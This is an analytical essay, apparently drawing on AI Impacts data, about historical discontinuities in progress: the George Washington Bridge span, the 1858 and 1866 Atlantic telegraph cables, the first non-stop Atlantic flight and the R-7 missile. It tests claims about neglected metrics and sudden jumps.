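Doig argues that engineers could already have built spans of 3,500 feet or more by 1910, but that the political capacity to do it was missing. Two states had to agree on where to cross, who would pay and who would be in charge. He may slightly overstate how settled the engineering was. Ammann said that new alloy steels, more accurate fabrication in the workshop, and better ways of calculating stresses and testing models had made so large a step possible, and some of these had probably improved since 1910. But nobody doubts that the organisational problem was severe,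 and even if spans of this length only became possible in 1920, builders could by then have made far longer spans than anybody was ordering.

### How the Port Authority paid for it

In December 1923 Ammann estimated that his bridge would cost no more than $30 million, or $25 million without the rail tracks. Lindenthal, who accused Ammann of stealing his ideas, correctly told the governor of New Jersey that $25 million was far too low. According to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the later projection was $55 million, with land the largest item, and the builders finished early and under that budget.

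The bridge was unlikely to get private funding. New Jersey's governor, George Silzer, sent Ammann to Dwight Morrow of the bank J. P. Morgan, who thought the bridge might well pay for itself but doubted enough private investors would back it. In New York, Governor Al Smith opposed private control of major crossings and had already vetoed a bill to allow it.

The two states had created the Port of New York Authority in 1921, mainly to improve rail freight. In 1925 it had no operating facilities, but it could sell bonds to fund the bridge and repay them with interest from tolls, so the states didn't need to raise the whole cost through taxes. Silzer pointed out that the bonds would also be exempt from tax, which lets a borrower offer a lower interest rate. Both legislatures approved the bridge in early 1925, and the Authority sold $20 million of bonds in 1926 and another $30 million in 1929.

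The plan depended on traffic forecasts. Ammann had started from ferry traffic and assumed three million vehicles in the first year, enough to cover the annual charges. Structure magazine reports that tolls readily paid back the debt, but Doig reports that during the Depression, traffic on this bridge and the Authority's three smaller ones did not bring in enough to cover their running costs and debt payments. The Authority would have been close to bankruptcy without income from the Holland Tunnel, which it had taken over in 1931. An ordinary company that built only this bridge might well have failed, so Morrow's doubts about private investors look reasonable.

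### Why the deck could be so thin

A heavy truck crossing a suspension bridge pulls the cable down at one point, and the deck tends to rise elsewhere. For a century, engineers had limited this wavelike motion with stiffening trusses, deep steel frameworks that run along the deck and spread each load over a long stretch of cable. These trusses require a lot of expensive steel.

Deflection theory accounts for the fact that the cables are already holding up the bridge itself. The weight of the deck and cables pulls the cables so tight that a truck can hardly change their shape. For two spans whose cables have the same sag, the dip under a truck is roughly proportional to the truck's weight divided by the span's weight. If a 3,000-ton span dips one foot, a 30,000-ton span dips little more than an inch under the same truck. A long, heavy span therefore needs much less stiffness for its length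 than a short, light one.

Long suspension bridges usually had a ratio of length to deck thickness of about 60 to 1, but Ammann used about 350 to 1. This reduced the deck thickness needed for a 3,500-foot span from 58 feet to 10.

Ammann learned from Wilhelm Ritter in Zurich that longer and heavier spans need less stiffening, which the French engineer Claude Navier had observed in 1823. Leon Moisseiff had used deflection theory to design the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909 with a span of about 1,470 feet. Moisseiff also designed the towers of the George Washington Bridge, and Structure magazine notes that he still did not completely trust the method. He loaded a large model of the towers to check the calculations.

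According to Structure magazine, Ammann and his contemporaries did not fully understand how wind affects a bridge, but the great weight of this one kept it steady enough. The same weight also made the trusses unnecessary.

Grace suggested two possible reasons for the jump, the new theory and an unusually worthwhile crossing. The theory saved a lot of money, but hardly enough to explain why nobody had built such a span before. An engineering-landmark nomination that Doig quotes puts the saving from leaving out the large trusses at about 15%, and Invention & Technology's *George Washington Bridge* puts the saving from Ammann's more flexible design at nearly $10 million. If $55 million was the price after a 15% saving, the bridge would have cost about $65 million without it.

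Giving up on heavy trains probably mattered more. Lindenthal's railway bridge would have cost at least three times as much as Ammann's, though it would also have carried far more traffic. Cars gave engineers a reason to bridge the Hudson, and also made it cheaper because they need a much lighter structure than freight trains do. Smithsonian magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s Glory* points out that Philadelphia and Detroit already had huge suspension bridges for cars.

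Stronger steel also helped, but it is unclear how much. Structure magazine describes the cable wire as three times stronger than any earlier wire and, in the same passage, as 10% stronger. The smaller figure is more plausible because the industry had been making bridge wire for decades.

### Whether anyone was trying to build longer spans

Bridge building was an active field in the 1920s. Three projects broke the record for suspension bridges between 1924 and 1929. These projects were expensive. The Delaware River Bridge alone cost $37 million. Several other organisations were trying to cross the lower Hudson, though most of them preferred tunnels.

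The jump came from inside this field. The Port Authority was new to bridges, but it hired people with experience in them. Ammann had supervised 95 engineers on Lindenthal's Hell Gate Bridge, then the largest arch bridge in the world. Moisseiff had designed the Manhattan Bridge, and the company that made the wire carried the Roebling family's name.

It is less clear that these people were trying to increase the record span. Engineers did care about it. Ammann recalled being excited in 1904 by the thought of a single span nearly twice as long as any in existence, and he later hoped that a dramatic design would win over the public. But the drivers, politicians and bondholders who paid for the bridge wanted a way across the river, and many of them would have accepted a tunnel, which has no span.

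The width of the river also helped determine the length of the span. The towers stand close to the two shores because a pier in the middle would have blocked ships. A span of 1,900 feet would have set a record, but it would have been too short to be useful on the lower Hudson. Earlier record spans seem to have depended on their rivers too. Builders had bridged the East River, the Delaware and the Detroit River, none of which needed a span much over 1,800 feet. The slow trend before 1931 may therefore reflect which rivers people wanted to cross more than how long a span engineers could build.

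AI Impacts chose span as its metric because it expected span to reflect technology more than spending. A rich builder can add more spans to a bridge more easily than make each one longer. The cost of the George Washington Bridge partly supports this. The bridge had twice the span of the Delaware River Bridge for at most about one and a half times the money. The comparison is rough because both totals include more than the span itself, but it suggests that the Port Authority did not set the record just by spending more.

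This makes the bridge the clearest inside jump of the three size records, but only partly a jump in a metric that people were pursuing. It is evidence against the neglect claim in its plain sense. Rohin Shah's version, which is about effort to improve the metric itself, holds up better because span was largely a by-product of the need to cross particular rivers.

Even so, the bridge does not fit well with the idea that competition uses up easy gains. Unlike the *Great Eastern*, it met an obvious demand, which engineers had been offering to meet since 1888. Competition did not close the gap, because a partly built bridge would earn no tolls. Somebody had to raise the full cost and get two states to agree.

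After the Port Authority built the George Washington Bridge, others followed quickly. The Golden Gate Bridge, on which Ammann was an adviser, opened in 1937 with a span 700 feet longer. AI Impacts counts it as another 19 years ahead of the trend.

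## The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

Experienced bridge builders made the jump in bridge spans, but the jump in the speed of transatlantic messages came from outside the shipping industry, which had held the record. Until August 1858, the fastest way to send news between Europe and North America was by steamship, which took about nine days at best. Then a telegraph cable on the sea bed carried short messages in a few hours. It failed within weeks, and in 1866 a better cable cut the time to a few minutes.

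### How fast ships carried messages

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the fastest existing system that could carry a 140-character message (roughly 25 words) across the ocean, whether or not anyone sent a message of exactly that length. Speed is measured in knots (nautical miles per hour) and equals the distance divided by the time needed for the whole message.

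Before the telegraph, letters crossed in the same ships as passengers, so AI Impacts used one set of records for both. From 1841 these come from the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* describes as sought after. Earlier records are much poorer, and AI Impacts did not look for jumps between 1493 and 1841 because it had too little data. It did measure a jump of 1,465 years between Columbus's first and second voyages, but one earlier crossing is too little to establish a trend, and the jump is not among the ten.

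Steamships made the Atlantic crossing much faster at the end of the 1830s. Hubbard and Winter (1988), in *North Atlantic Mail Sailings 1840-75*, report that the main American sailing lines took 20 to 24 days to cross eastward, and the earliest commercial steamers took 14 to 16. The difference was greater westward, because sailing ships had the prevailing wind against them.

After that the gains were smaller. The record rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 in 1856, about 0.21 knots a year. On a crossing of 3,060 nautical miles, that shortened the fastest trip by about four hours a year.

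| Carrier | Year | Speed in knots | Time for about 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record steamship | 1841 | 10.98 | 11.6 days |
| Record steamship | 1856 | 14.15 | 9 days |
| First telegraph cable | 1858 | 455 | about 4 hours |
| Second telegraph cable | 1866 | 35,381 | about 3 minutes |

Even these small gains took much more power and coal. The British company Cunard ran its first mail steamer, the *Britannia* of 1840, at 8.5 knots with engines of 710 horsepower. Its *Persia* of 1856 ran at 13.1 knots with 3,600 horsepower. The *Persia* was about 50% faster, but it used five times the power and almost twice the coal per crossing. Any easy gains in steamship speed seem to have been gone by then.

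### What governments and shipping lines paid for speed

Hubbard and Winter list 30 shipping lines that had contracts to carry mail across the North Atlantic at some time between 1840 and 1875, but only a few ran at once. The four main lines in the early 1850s were Cunard and the American-owned Collins, Ocean and Havre lines. Together the four carried about 3.9 million letters in 1851.

Governments paid these lines generously. The British Admiralty paid Cunard £188,040 a year, or about $940,000. The United States Congress gave Collins $385,000 a year at first and $858,000 from 1852. The Ocean Line's contract was worth $200,000 a year and the Havre Line's $150,000. At their peak, these payments totaled more than $2.1 million a year, although the governments recovered part of it from postage.

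Most of the money paid for regular sailings and national prestige, but some of it clearly paid for speed. Edward Collins had promised that his ships would be faster than any others. In 1855 he told Congress that high speed cost an extra $2,800 in coal and $5,000 in repairs on each voyage. Over 26 round trips, that is about $200,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the subsidy. An American naval engineer calculated that a Collins ship would burn 850 tons of coal on a ten-day crossing and 590 tons on a twelve-day one.

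Merchants also cared about much smaller savings of time. From 1853 the New York post office sometimes kept a clerk on the wharf to accept letters until ten minutes before a steamer left. In 1859 mail ships began to stop at Queenstown in Ireland so that trains and a ferry could take the London mail the rest of the way, which saved about twelve hours.

The race between Collins and Cunard did little to speed up ordinary letters. Between 1850 and 1857 an average crossing took about 12 days with either company, and the averages did not improve much. Merchants benefited more from the extra sailings, which doubled in number. Until 1856 the two companies secretly pooled their earnings from passengers and cargo, while still competing on service.

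The race badly damaged the Collins Line. Its *Arctic* sank after a collision in 1854, killing more than 300 people, and its *Pacific* disappeared in 1856 with nearly 200 aboard. Congress cut the line's subsidy in 1857, and it closed in January 1858, seven months before the first telegraph message crossed the ocean.

### Cyrus Field and the Atlantic cable

Companies had been building telegraph lines on land since the 1840s, and in 1851 a cable under the English Channel connected Britain with France. News still crossed the Atlantic by ship. When a Cunard steamer called at Halifax, Nova Scotia, the New York Associated Press sent the ship's news ahead by telegraph.

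Closing that gap took an unbroken cable more than 1,600 miles long. A ship had to lower it into deep water without snapping it, and one fault in the insulation could ruin the whole cable. The distance also slowed signalling, because a pulse of current spreads out as it travels along an underwater cable, and operators had to wait for one pulse to fade before sending another.

Cyrus Field, an American businessman, seems to have led all five attempts to lay the cable: one in 1857, two in 1858, one in 1865 and one in 1866. Grace notes that he invested substantial money of his own, kept raising more and formed new companies after failures. His Atlantic Telegraph Company started in 1856 with capital of £350,000, or about $1.7 million. The British government promised it £14,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Cunard received.

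The second attempt to lay the cable in 1858 succeeded. Operators in Newfoundland began sending test messages on 10 August, and operators at Valentia, in Ireland, first read one two days later. New York celebrated with fireworks. In September the insulation decayed over several days, and the cable failed after a month to six weeks of poor service.

The public then lost confidence in the idea. Field failed to revive the company and could not raise enough money until 1864, when the railway builder Thomas Brassey and the merchant John Pender helped. In July 1865 the *Great Eastern*, an oversized passenger ship that had failed on the Atlantic run, set out with a new cable. The cable snapped after 1,062 miles and its end sank. Field then formed the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, and in 1866 the same ship laid a cable that lasted.

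Field gained a rival in 1865, when Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, began building a line to Europe in the opposite direction, through British Columbia, Alaska and Siberia, with only a short cable under the Bering Strait. It gave up the project after the Atlantic cable succeeded. So at least two companies were trying to connect the continents by telegraph in the last year before the 1866 jump, whereas nobody had a funded attempt under way on the Atlantic between 1858 and 1864.

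### Why only short messages got faster

The 1858 cable was extremely slow by later standards. One 98-word message took 16 hours, or about six words an hour. At that pace a message of 1,400 words would take nine and a half days, roughly as long as a fast steamship took to cross the Atlantic. Grace therefore estimates that a finished letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

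The size of the jump also depends on the length of the message. For the length AI Impacts chose, 140 characters or 25 words, the cable was 32 times as fast as the record ship. For 400 words it was only twice as fast, which would be a moderate jump, equal to about 65 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump counts as large for messages of up to about 320 words. AI Impacts compares speeds instead of times, and the cable's route was much shorter than the ships', so by this measure the cable stops being faster at about 800 words rather than 1,400. AI Impacts describes its choice of length as somewhat arbitrary, but most urgent commercial news would probably fit within 320 words, so the choice matters less than it might seem.

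The 1866 cable removed most of this limitation. It handled 8 words a minute (Pingdom, *Transatlantic cable handled 8 words a minute in 1866*). At that rate, it could have carried about 110,000 words in nine and a half days, the length of a long novel.

Hardly anyone could have afforded to use the cable that way. Pingdom reports that the first price was $10 a word, with a ten-word minimum. An ordinary letter cost 24 cents to send, so the shortest telegram cost about 400 times as much. Ships still carried most written messages. Postal rates fell sharply after 1867, and the number of letters between Britain and the United States rose from 3.9 million that year to 6.7 million in 1870. Crossings also got a little shorter, falling to eight or nine days in the 1860s, according to *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*.

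The cable would probably not have shown up as a jump on a broader measure. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies how much information a technology can carry by how far it can carry it. The Atlantic cable went much further than earlier cables but carried very little information. AI Impacts had expected message speed across one ocean to be more prone to jumps than message speed in general, because the narrower measure leaves out every technology that works only on land or over short distances.

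### How the record could jump twice in eight years

For the first cable, AI Impacts drew a straight line through the steamship records of 1841 and 1856. Its rate is 0.2113 knots a year, so:

(455 − 14.15) ÷ 0.2113 − 2 ≈ 2,084 years

This is within a year of the published figure of 2,085. The jump is still large if the record had instead been growing by a constant percentage, about 1.7% a year, because it would then equal roughly 200 years of progress.

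The second cable is more complicated, because the record it broke was already far above the old trend. One fast point was not enough for AI Impacts to start a new trend, so the earlier rate for 1866 was the average from the steamship record of 1841 to the cable of 1858, about 26 knots a year. The cable had raised the rate more than a hundredfold, but its successor was 78 times as fast again:

(35,381 − 455) ÷ 26.1 − 8 ≈ 1,330 years

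AI Impacts puts the jump from the 1866 cable at 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate. Starting the trend line in 1856 instead, just before the first jump, would make that rate much higher, but the 1866 jump would still equal about 150 years of progress.

The assumption of a straight-line trend matters far more here than it did for the first cable. The rise from 11 knots in 1841 to 455 in 1858 is growth of about 24% a year. At that rate, a further 78-fold rise would have taken about 20 years. The second cable achieved it in eight, so it was only 12 years early and would barely count as a moderate jump.

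Neither curve is a sensible forecast, since both run through a series of ships and then a telegraph cable. It is safer to compare the two cables directly. The 1866 cable could send 8 words a minute, and the 1858 cable about a tenth of a word. The first cable gave only a few weeks of bad service. If it had never worked at all, AI Impacts would have compared the second one with ships, and the straight line of 0.2113 knots a year would have given a jump of about 167,000 years.

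### Whether anyone had neglected message speed

In the 1850s, people were trying to get messages across the Atlantic faster. Several companies competed on speed, two governments spent millions of dollars on the mail, and merchants went to some trouble to save half a day. Speed was only part of what the shipping lines sold, and Cunard often preferred safety. But speed was much closer to the purpose of a mail ship than a long span is to the purpose of a bridge.

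AI Impacts found weak support in these years for the claim that large jumps came in neglected measures, because people paid attention to crossing speed and the passenger record rose in small steps. The message record is evidence against the claim, because it jumped twice even though messages were at first carried on the same ships, whose speed received the same attention.

The jump in the speed of transatlantic messages came from outside shipping. Shipowners had worked on hulls and engines, and no improvement to these could have carried a message across the Atlantic in four hours. Ships laid the cables, but the telegraph companies planned and paid for them.

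So the method is the better candidate for neglect. Very few companies were trying to lay a cable across the Atlantic, and most of them depended on the same man. Field's company started with £350,000, less than the mail lines received in subsidies in one good year. By that comparison, the cable looks like a cheap opportunity that the people paying for faster mail had mostly passed over.

Laying an Atlantic cable was difficult, though. Three of the five attempts failed outright, and another produced a cable that soon stopped working. Investors who refused to pay for a new one in 1860 knew about the idea and had just watched it fail. People may have stayed away because the project could not pay off in small steps. Half an Atlantic cable was useless, so a backer had to risk the full cost for a single large reward, whereas a shipowner could add a slightly bigger engine and earn something from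 it at once.

Neglect also seems to have affected the date of the first cable much more than the size of the jump. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast communication forward by years without changing either discontinuity by much. A calculation for the 1858 cable supports this. If nobody had laid a working cable until 1878, and ships had kept improving at the same rate, they would have reached about 19 knots, and the jump would still have equaled about 2,060 years of progress at that rate.

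More competition would have reduced that jump only if it had produced something between a ship and a working cable, and it is hard to see what that could have been. A cable ten times slower than the one of 1858 would still have delivered 25 words in less than two days, an improvement equal to nearly 150 years of progress. The Galway Line, an Irish company founded in 1858, planned to combine the two technologies by carrying telegrams by ship to Newfoundland and sending them on by wire, but its ships were so slow that a good mail steamer straight to New York was quicker. The first cable is a good example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano that there isn't always a weaker device that does much of the same job.

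It fits the second cable less well, because slower cables were possible. During the six years when Field could not raise the money, engineers were laying cables in other seas, including one in the Persian Gulf in 1864, and learning to make better ones. That experience did not improve the Atlantic record until somebody paid for another attempt. The 1866 cable was apparently about twice as heavy as the first, and it benefited from eight years of improvements all at once. If two or three companies had kept trying after 1858, one might well have managed one word a minute in 1861 and three in 1863, and the 78-fold gain would have come in steps.

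## The first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile

The telegraph carried messages across the Atlantic, but people and weapons still had to go by ship. The fastest passenger liners therefore held the speed records for moving both a person and a bomb across the ocean. In June 1919 two British airmen broke both records by flying from Newfoundland to Ireland. In 1957 a Soviet missile, the R-7, broke the record for weapons again.

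As with messages, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts any real system that could have made the delivery. The table lists every jump of ten years or more that the group found after 1841 in this trend and the matching one for passengers.

| Year | Craft | Speed in knots | Years of earlier progress | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 | Both |
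| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 | Both |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor airliner | 174 | 19 | Both |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation airliner | 288 | 25 | Both |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 | Payloads |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 | Passengers |
| 1974 | SR-71 spy plane | 1,569 | 21 | Passengers |

Only the 1919 flight and the R-7 were jumps of more than a century of progress. In both cases, a new kind of machine had become much faster than the record holder before it could cross the ocean, so the record rose by the whole difference as soon as the machine could make the crossing.

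### How a range threshold produces a jump

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Flyer of 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots. Liners did not average that speed across the Atlantic until 1909. Grace therefore reckons that if the Flyer had been able to cross, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, a lead too small for AI Impacts to count. That estimate is generous, because it compares the Flyer's brief top speed with the liners' average over thousands of miles.

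The Wright Flyer could not have crossed the Atlantic. Early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the shortest useful route across is about 1,600 miles. An aeroplane's speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until it had the range to get across. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but the record did not reflect this until 1919, when one first made the crossing non-stop.

The liner speed record rose by about 0.22 knots a year between 1841 and 1909. Aeroplane speeds rose from the Flyer's 26 knots to 106 knots in 16 years, an average of 5 knots a year, or about 22 times the liner rate. Each extra year that aeroplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic therefore added more than twenty years of liner progress to the eventual jump.

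The NC-4, an American flying boat, shows how much the threshold mattered. It crossed the Atlantic in stages in May 1919, a few weeks before the first non-stop flight. Hassard's *The Great Trans-Atlantic Air Race 1919* gives its average speed on the long leg to the Azores as 90 knots, more than three times the speed of the best liner. But it had to stop for fuel, repairs and weather, so the whole journey from New York to Plymouth took 23 days, compared with about five for a fast liner.

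There was no comparable jump in general airspeed records, which did not require crossing an ocean. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump in those records of more than ten years of progress, a 19-year jump in 1956.

A threshold also complicates the neglect claim, which predicts that more effort will make jumps smaller. Spending more on aeroplanes' range would have made the jump smaller by getting them across the ocean while they were still slow, but spending more on their speed would have made it larger, because they would have been further ahead of the liners when they first crossed.

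### What governments paid for fast liners

The speed of liners received plenty of attention. In 1903 the British government agreed to help the Cunard company build two very fast ships, the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*. Hansard (1906), the official report of Parliament, gives the terms as £150,000 a year for twenty years, plus a construction loan at 2.75% interest. The loan was probably £2.6 million, the figure given in both the question put to the minister and National Museums Liverpool's *Lusitania*, although the minister's printed answer limits it to £2 million.

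The main argument Cunard's chairman had given for the money was that Britain should regain its supremacy on the Atlantic. The government also had a military reason. A minister in Hansard (1913) describes the £150,000 as payment for the right to use the two ships as armed cruisers.

The German liner *Deutschland* reached 23.06 knots in 1900, and the *Mauretania* reached 26.06 in 1909, a speed no liner beat for twenty years. The yearly payments added up to £3 million, so Britain paid about £1 million for each extra knot, though it also got two potential warships. By 1909 other companies had lost interest in the race. The *Deutschland* vibrated so badly that part of its stern broke off. Its owner, Hamburg America, and the British White Star Line turned to larger, slower and more comfortable ships. *Invention & Technology* notes that almost every great Atlantic liner needed open or hidden subsidies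 to cover its costs.

AI Impacts contrasts this period with the later age of flight, when people seem to have cared less about the Atlantic record. In 1979, for example, a crew set the record for a subsonic airliner in an aeroplane built in 1965, apparently without much planning. The table fits this contrast, with one jump of ten years in almost seven decades of liners and four moderate jumps by aircraft between 1938 and 1974. But when few people try for a record, the list of attempts has gaps, which can make steady progress look like a jump. AI Impacts found no records for the 15 years before Concorde.

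The *Oregon* was the one liner that did produce a jump in speed. Its builder, William Pearce, took an unusual gamble by fitting the most powerful engines he could and sacrificing almost everything else to speed. The ship burned so much coal that it was uneconomic, and its first owner defaulted on the payments.

### The race from Newfoundland

In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 to the first person to fly the Atlantic in either direction within 72 continuous hours. Hartley's *Crossing the Atlantic in 1919, Part I* reprints the announcement. The newspaper suspended the contest during the First World War and reopened it in 1918. Seventeen teams wanted to try, according to Fear of Landing's *Alcock and Brown*, but by March 1919 only four were serious contenders. The British aircraft makers Sopwith, Martinsyde, Handley Page and Vickers each backed one.

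The teams gathered in Newfoundland because it was the part of North America nearest to Europe and the prevailing wind would be behind them (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, *Aviation*). The island had no airstrips. Arthur Whitten Brown, the navigator for Vickers, describes the search for a site in *Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours* (1920). One landowner asked $25,000 to rent out a meadow, though land on the island sold for 35 cents an acre. Thirty labourers eventually levelled walls and blasted boulders to join several fields into a 500-yard runway.

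The teams wanted to be the first across, not the fastest. Brown's route from coast to coast was 1,680 nautical miles, and an aeroplane could have covered it in 72 hours at an average of 23 knots, which is slower than the *Mauretania*. Their employers had other reasons to compete. They had thrived during the war and, according to Advertiser.ie's *‘A new breed of pilot emerged’*, now had to prove that they were commercially viable in an uncertain peace.

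The US Navy was also preparing its flying boats in Newfoundland, outside the contest and on a much larger scale. Hassard counts about a hundred supporting ships. A contemporary tribute that Century Ireland reprints gives 60, and contrasts the Navy's flight with that of the British pilot Harry Hawker, who had nobody to patrol his route.

When news came that the NC-4 had reached the Azores, two of the British teams decided to leave at once in poor conditions. Hawker and his navigator, Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve, took off on 18 May and came down in the sea 14 hours later with engine trouble. A Danish ship rescued them. Frederick Raynham and C. W. F. Morgan crashed on takeoff the same day.

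John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown set off on 14 June in a Vickers Vimy, a twin-engined bomber with extra fuel tanks in place of its bombs. During the night they lost control in thick cloud and fell to less than a hundred feet above the waves. Snow then covered the fuel gauge, and Brown had to kneel outside the cockpit to wipe it clean. They landed nose-down in an Irish bog after 16 hours and 28 minutes in the air. The ocean crossing took 15 hours and 57 minutes, at an average of 105 to 106 knots.

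The jump would have been similar in size whoever won, because all the teams were flying aeroplanes several times faster than a liner. According to Hassard, Raynham believed he could give Hawker a three-hour start and still beat him. Having four competitors made an early crossing more likely, but none of them had a slow aeroplane that could have taken the record first.

An airship might have crossed the Atlantic before the Vimy. On 15 May the US Navy's C-5 arrived in Newfoundland after flying 1,177 miles non-stop from New York at an average of about 40 knots. A gale then tore it from its moorings and blew it out to sea with nobody aboard. If it had crossed the Atlantic at 40 knots, it would have been about 53 years ahead of the trend in liner speeds. The Vimy's jump a month later would then have shrunk to about 175 years by AI Impacts' usual method, which is still large.

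### How large the 1919 jump was

AI Impacts' figure agrees closely with a straight line through the liner records of 1841 and 1909:

(106 − 26.06) ÷ 0.2218 − 10 ≈ 350 years

If liner speeds had instead been growing by a constant percentage, about 1.3% a year, the jump would equal almost exactly 100 years of progress, which would put it on the border between large and moderate.

Brown also credits much of the speed to a strong following wind. If the wind added 30 knots throughout the crossing, as he measured near the end, the Vimy would have flown at about 76 knots in still air. That would amount to about 215 years of progress on the straight line and 74 on the percentage curve. The flight is far ahead of the liners in every version, but the jump can safely be called "large" only on the straight line.

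AI Impacts says it looked for systems that could have delivered a living person "with high probability". The aeroplanes of 1919 do not seem to have met that test. Of the three British crews that tried to cross that spring, one crashed on take-off, one came down in the sea and the third nearly did. Brown thought it extraordinary that nobody had died. Regular passenger flights did not begin until the 1930s. A stricter rule would have made the aeroplane's jump later and probably bigger, because the Condor of 1938 was much faster than the Vimy, while liners had gained only a few knots. However, passenger airships would have taken some of that gain first.

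### Whether anyone had neglected the aeroplane

The 1919 jump came from aircraft rather than ships, so whether easy gains remained in aircraft matters more than whether they remained in liners. Aviation was a small field before 1914. Brown calls it "a costly and dangerous pastime" and says that only two or three of the great engineering companies had departments for it.

The war changed this within a few years. Before the United States entered the war, its Army had just over 1,150 people working on aviation, and its Navy and Marines had 235, according to the American Battle Monuments Commission. In July 1917 Congress voted $640 million for military aircraft, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as the largest sum the country had ever voted for a single purpose. At pre-war exchange rates that is nearly 900 times Cunard's yearly payment. American money did not pay for the Vimy, but Britain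 was spending heavily too. Sopwith alone supplied more than 18,000 aircraft to the war effort. Vickers designed the Vimy to bomb Berlin, but the war ended before it could.

So the aeroplane was one of the best-funded technologies in the world when it took the Atlantic record. The flight was cheap by comparison. Brown says that firms in such contests usually spent far more than the prize, but even a cost of £50,000 would have been only a third of what Cunard received each year. The flight's low cost is poor evidence that aeroplanes were neglected, because governments had already paid to develop the bomber.

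The neglect claim fits the years before 1914 better. If governments had spent as freely on aircraft in 1905 as they did in 1917, somebody would probably have flown the Atlantic sooner. But the jump might not have been much smaller, because the same money would have made aeroplanes faster as well as longer-ranged. The war may also have delayed the flight a little, because the authorities banned Atlantic attempts until after the armistice. The Vimy landed with enough fuel for another ten hours, which suggests that aeroplanes had comfortably passed the range needed for the crossing.

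For nearly everyone who worked on aircraft, transatlantic speed was a by-product of other goals. Air forces wanted fast fighters and bombers that could carry heavy loads a long way, and the *Daily Mail* wanted a spectacular crossing. This supports Rohin Shah's version of the neglect claim, which is about effort aimed at the metric itself, but not the plain version.

### Why a missile that crosses the ocean must be fast

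An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile can't, because its engines burn for only a few minutes and it coasts the rest of the way like a thrown stone. How far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range comes from climbing at 45 degrees:

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. To travel 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, a missile needs a speed of about 5,000 metres per second. Some of that speed carries it upwards. The part that carries it over the ground is about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, which agrees with Grace's estimate of about 7,000.

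A weapon flying from the Soviet Union to the United States had much further to go, so it had to be faster still. *Intercontinental ballistic missile*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 5,500 kilometres as the usual minimum range for such a missile. AI Impacts thinks the R-7 averaged at least 5,000 knots and more probably 10,000. Grace roughly estimates that the shortest time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

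Uncertainty about the missile's exact speed makes little difference. AI Impacts calculates that the jump would have fallen below 100 years only if the missile's ground speed had been below 2,314 knots. A missile that slow would have come down within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s would therefore have broken the record by a wide margin.

### The missiles and their rivals

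The Soviet government ordered the R-7 in 1954 from a design bureau under Sergei Korolev. The R-7's first successful test came in August 1957. The American equivalent, the Atlas, first flew in June 1957 but failed, and it did not fly its full range until November 1958. Without the R-7, the Atlas would have made almost the same jump about 15 months later.

The Atlas had a slow start. The US Army Air Forces gave the aircraft maker Convair a contract for long-range missile research in 1946, but cancelled it the next year to save money. The Air Force revived the work on a small scale in 1951. In January 1961 President Eisenhower told Congress that spending on long-range ballistic missiles had not reached a million dollars a year until 1953.

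Then the American government changed its mind, as thermonuclear bombs were becoming light enough for a missile to carry. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up the Atlas, and in 1955 Eisenhower gave intercontinental missiles the highest national priority. By 1957 American spending on ballistic missiles of all kinds had passed a billion dollars a year. The Soviet Union did not publish a budget for the R-7, so nobody can properly compare the two countries' spending, but the Soviet government had put some of its best engineers on the project and built a new launch site for it.

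Both countries were also paying for other ways to do the same job. The American B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the Soviet Union was building two long-range bombers, the Tu-95 and the M-4. Each country was also developing cruise missiles, which fly under power like small pilotless aeroplanes. The American Snark flew at about the speed of a jet airliner. The Navaho was meant to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, but the Air Force cancelled it in July 1957 after spending about $700 million. The Soviet Burya, which had a similar speed, never entered service either.

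Until 1953, the United States spent very little on ballistic missiles and a great deal on the alternatives. This resembles the case of the Atlantic telegraph, in which governments paid generously for fast mail steamers while few people backed a cable. In both cases, many people were pursuing the goal, but few were working on the method that eventually won. The Soviet Union had a stronger reason to back the missile early, because American bombers could use bases in Europe and Asia but Soviet bombers had no bases near the United States.

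The intercontinental missile resembled a neglected opportunity except in its cost. A small company could not have taken the record with a cheap missile at any point between the first serious American funding and the first full-range flight. The programme required new engines, guidance systems and materials that could survive re-entry, all working together. Spending had risen about a thousandfold in five years before the Atlas flew.

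The first missile was also a poor weapon. Crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare an R-7 for launch, according to New Space Economy, and its huge launch sites were impossible to hide from American spy planes. Grace's figure of 24 minutes excludes this preparation time. With it included, an unprepared R-7 could take longer to reach New York than the 14-hour aeroplane in her comparison. The Soviet Union declared the missile operational in 1959 and soon replaced it. The military value of missiles rose more gradually than their speed across the Atlantic.

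### How large the missile's jump was

AI Impacts' two figures, 500 years for a missile at 10,000 knots and 100 years for one at 2,314, imply that the record had been rising by about 19 knots a year. Taking the Constellation of 1945 as the previous record gives:

(10,000 − 288) ÷ 19 − 12 ≈ 500 years

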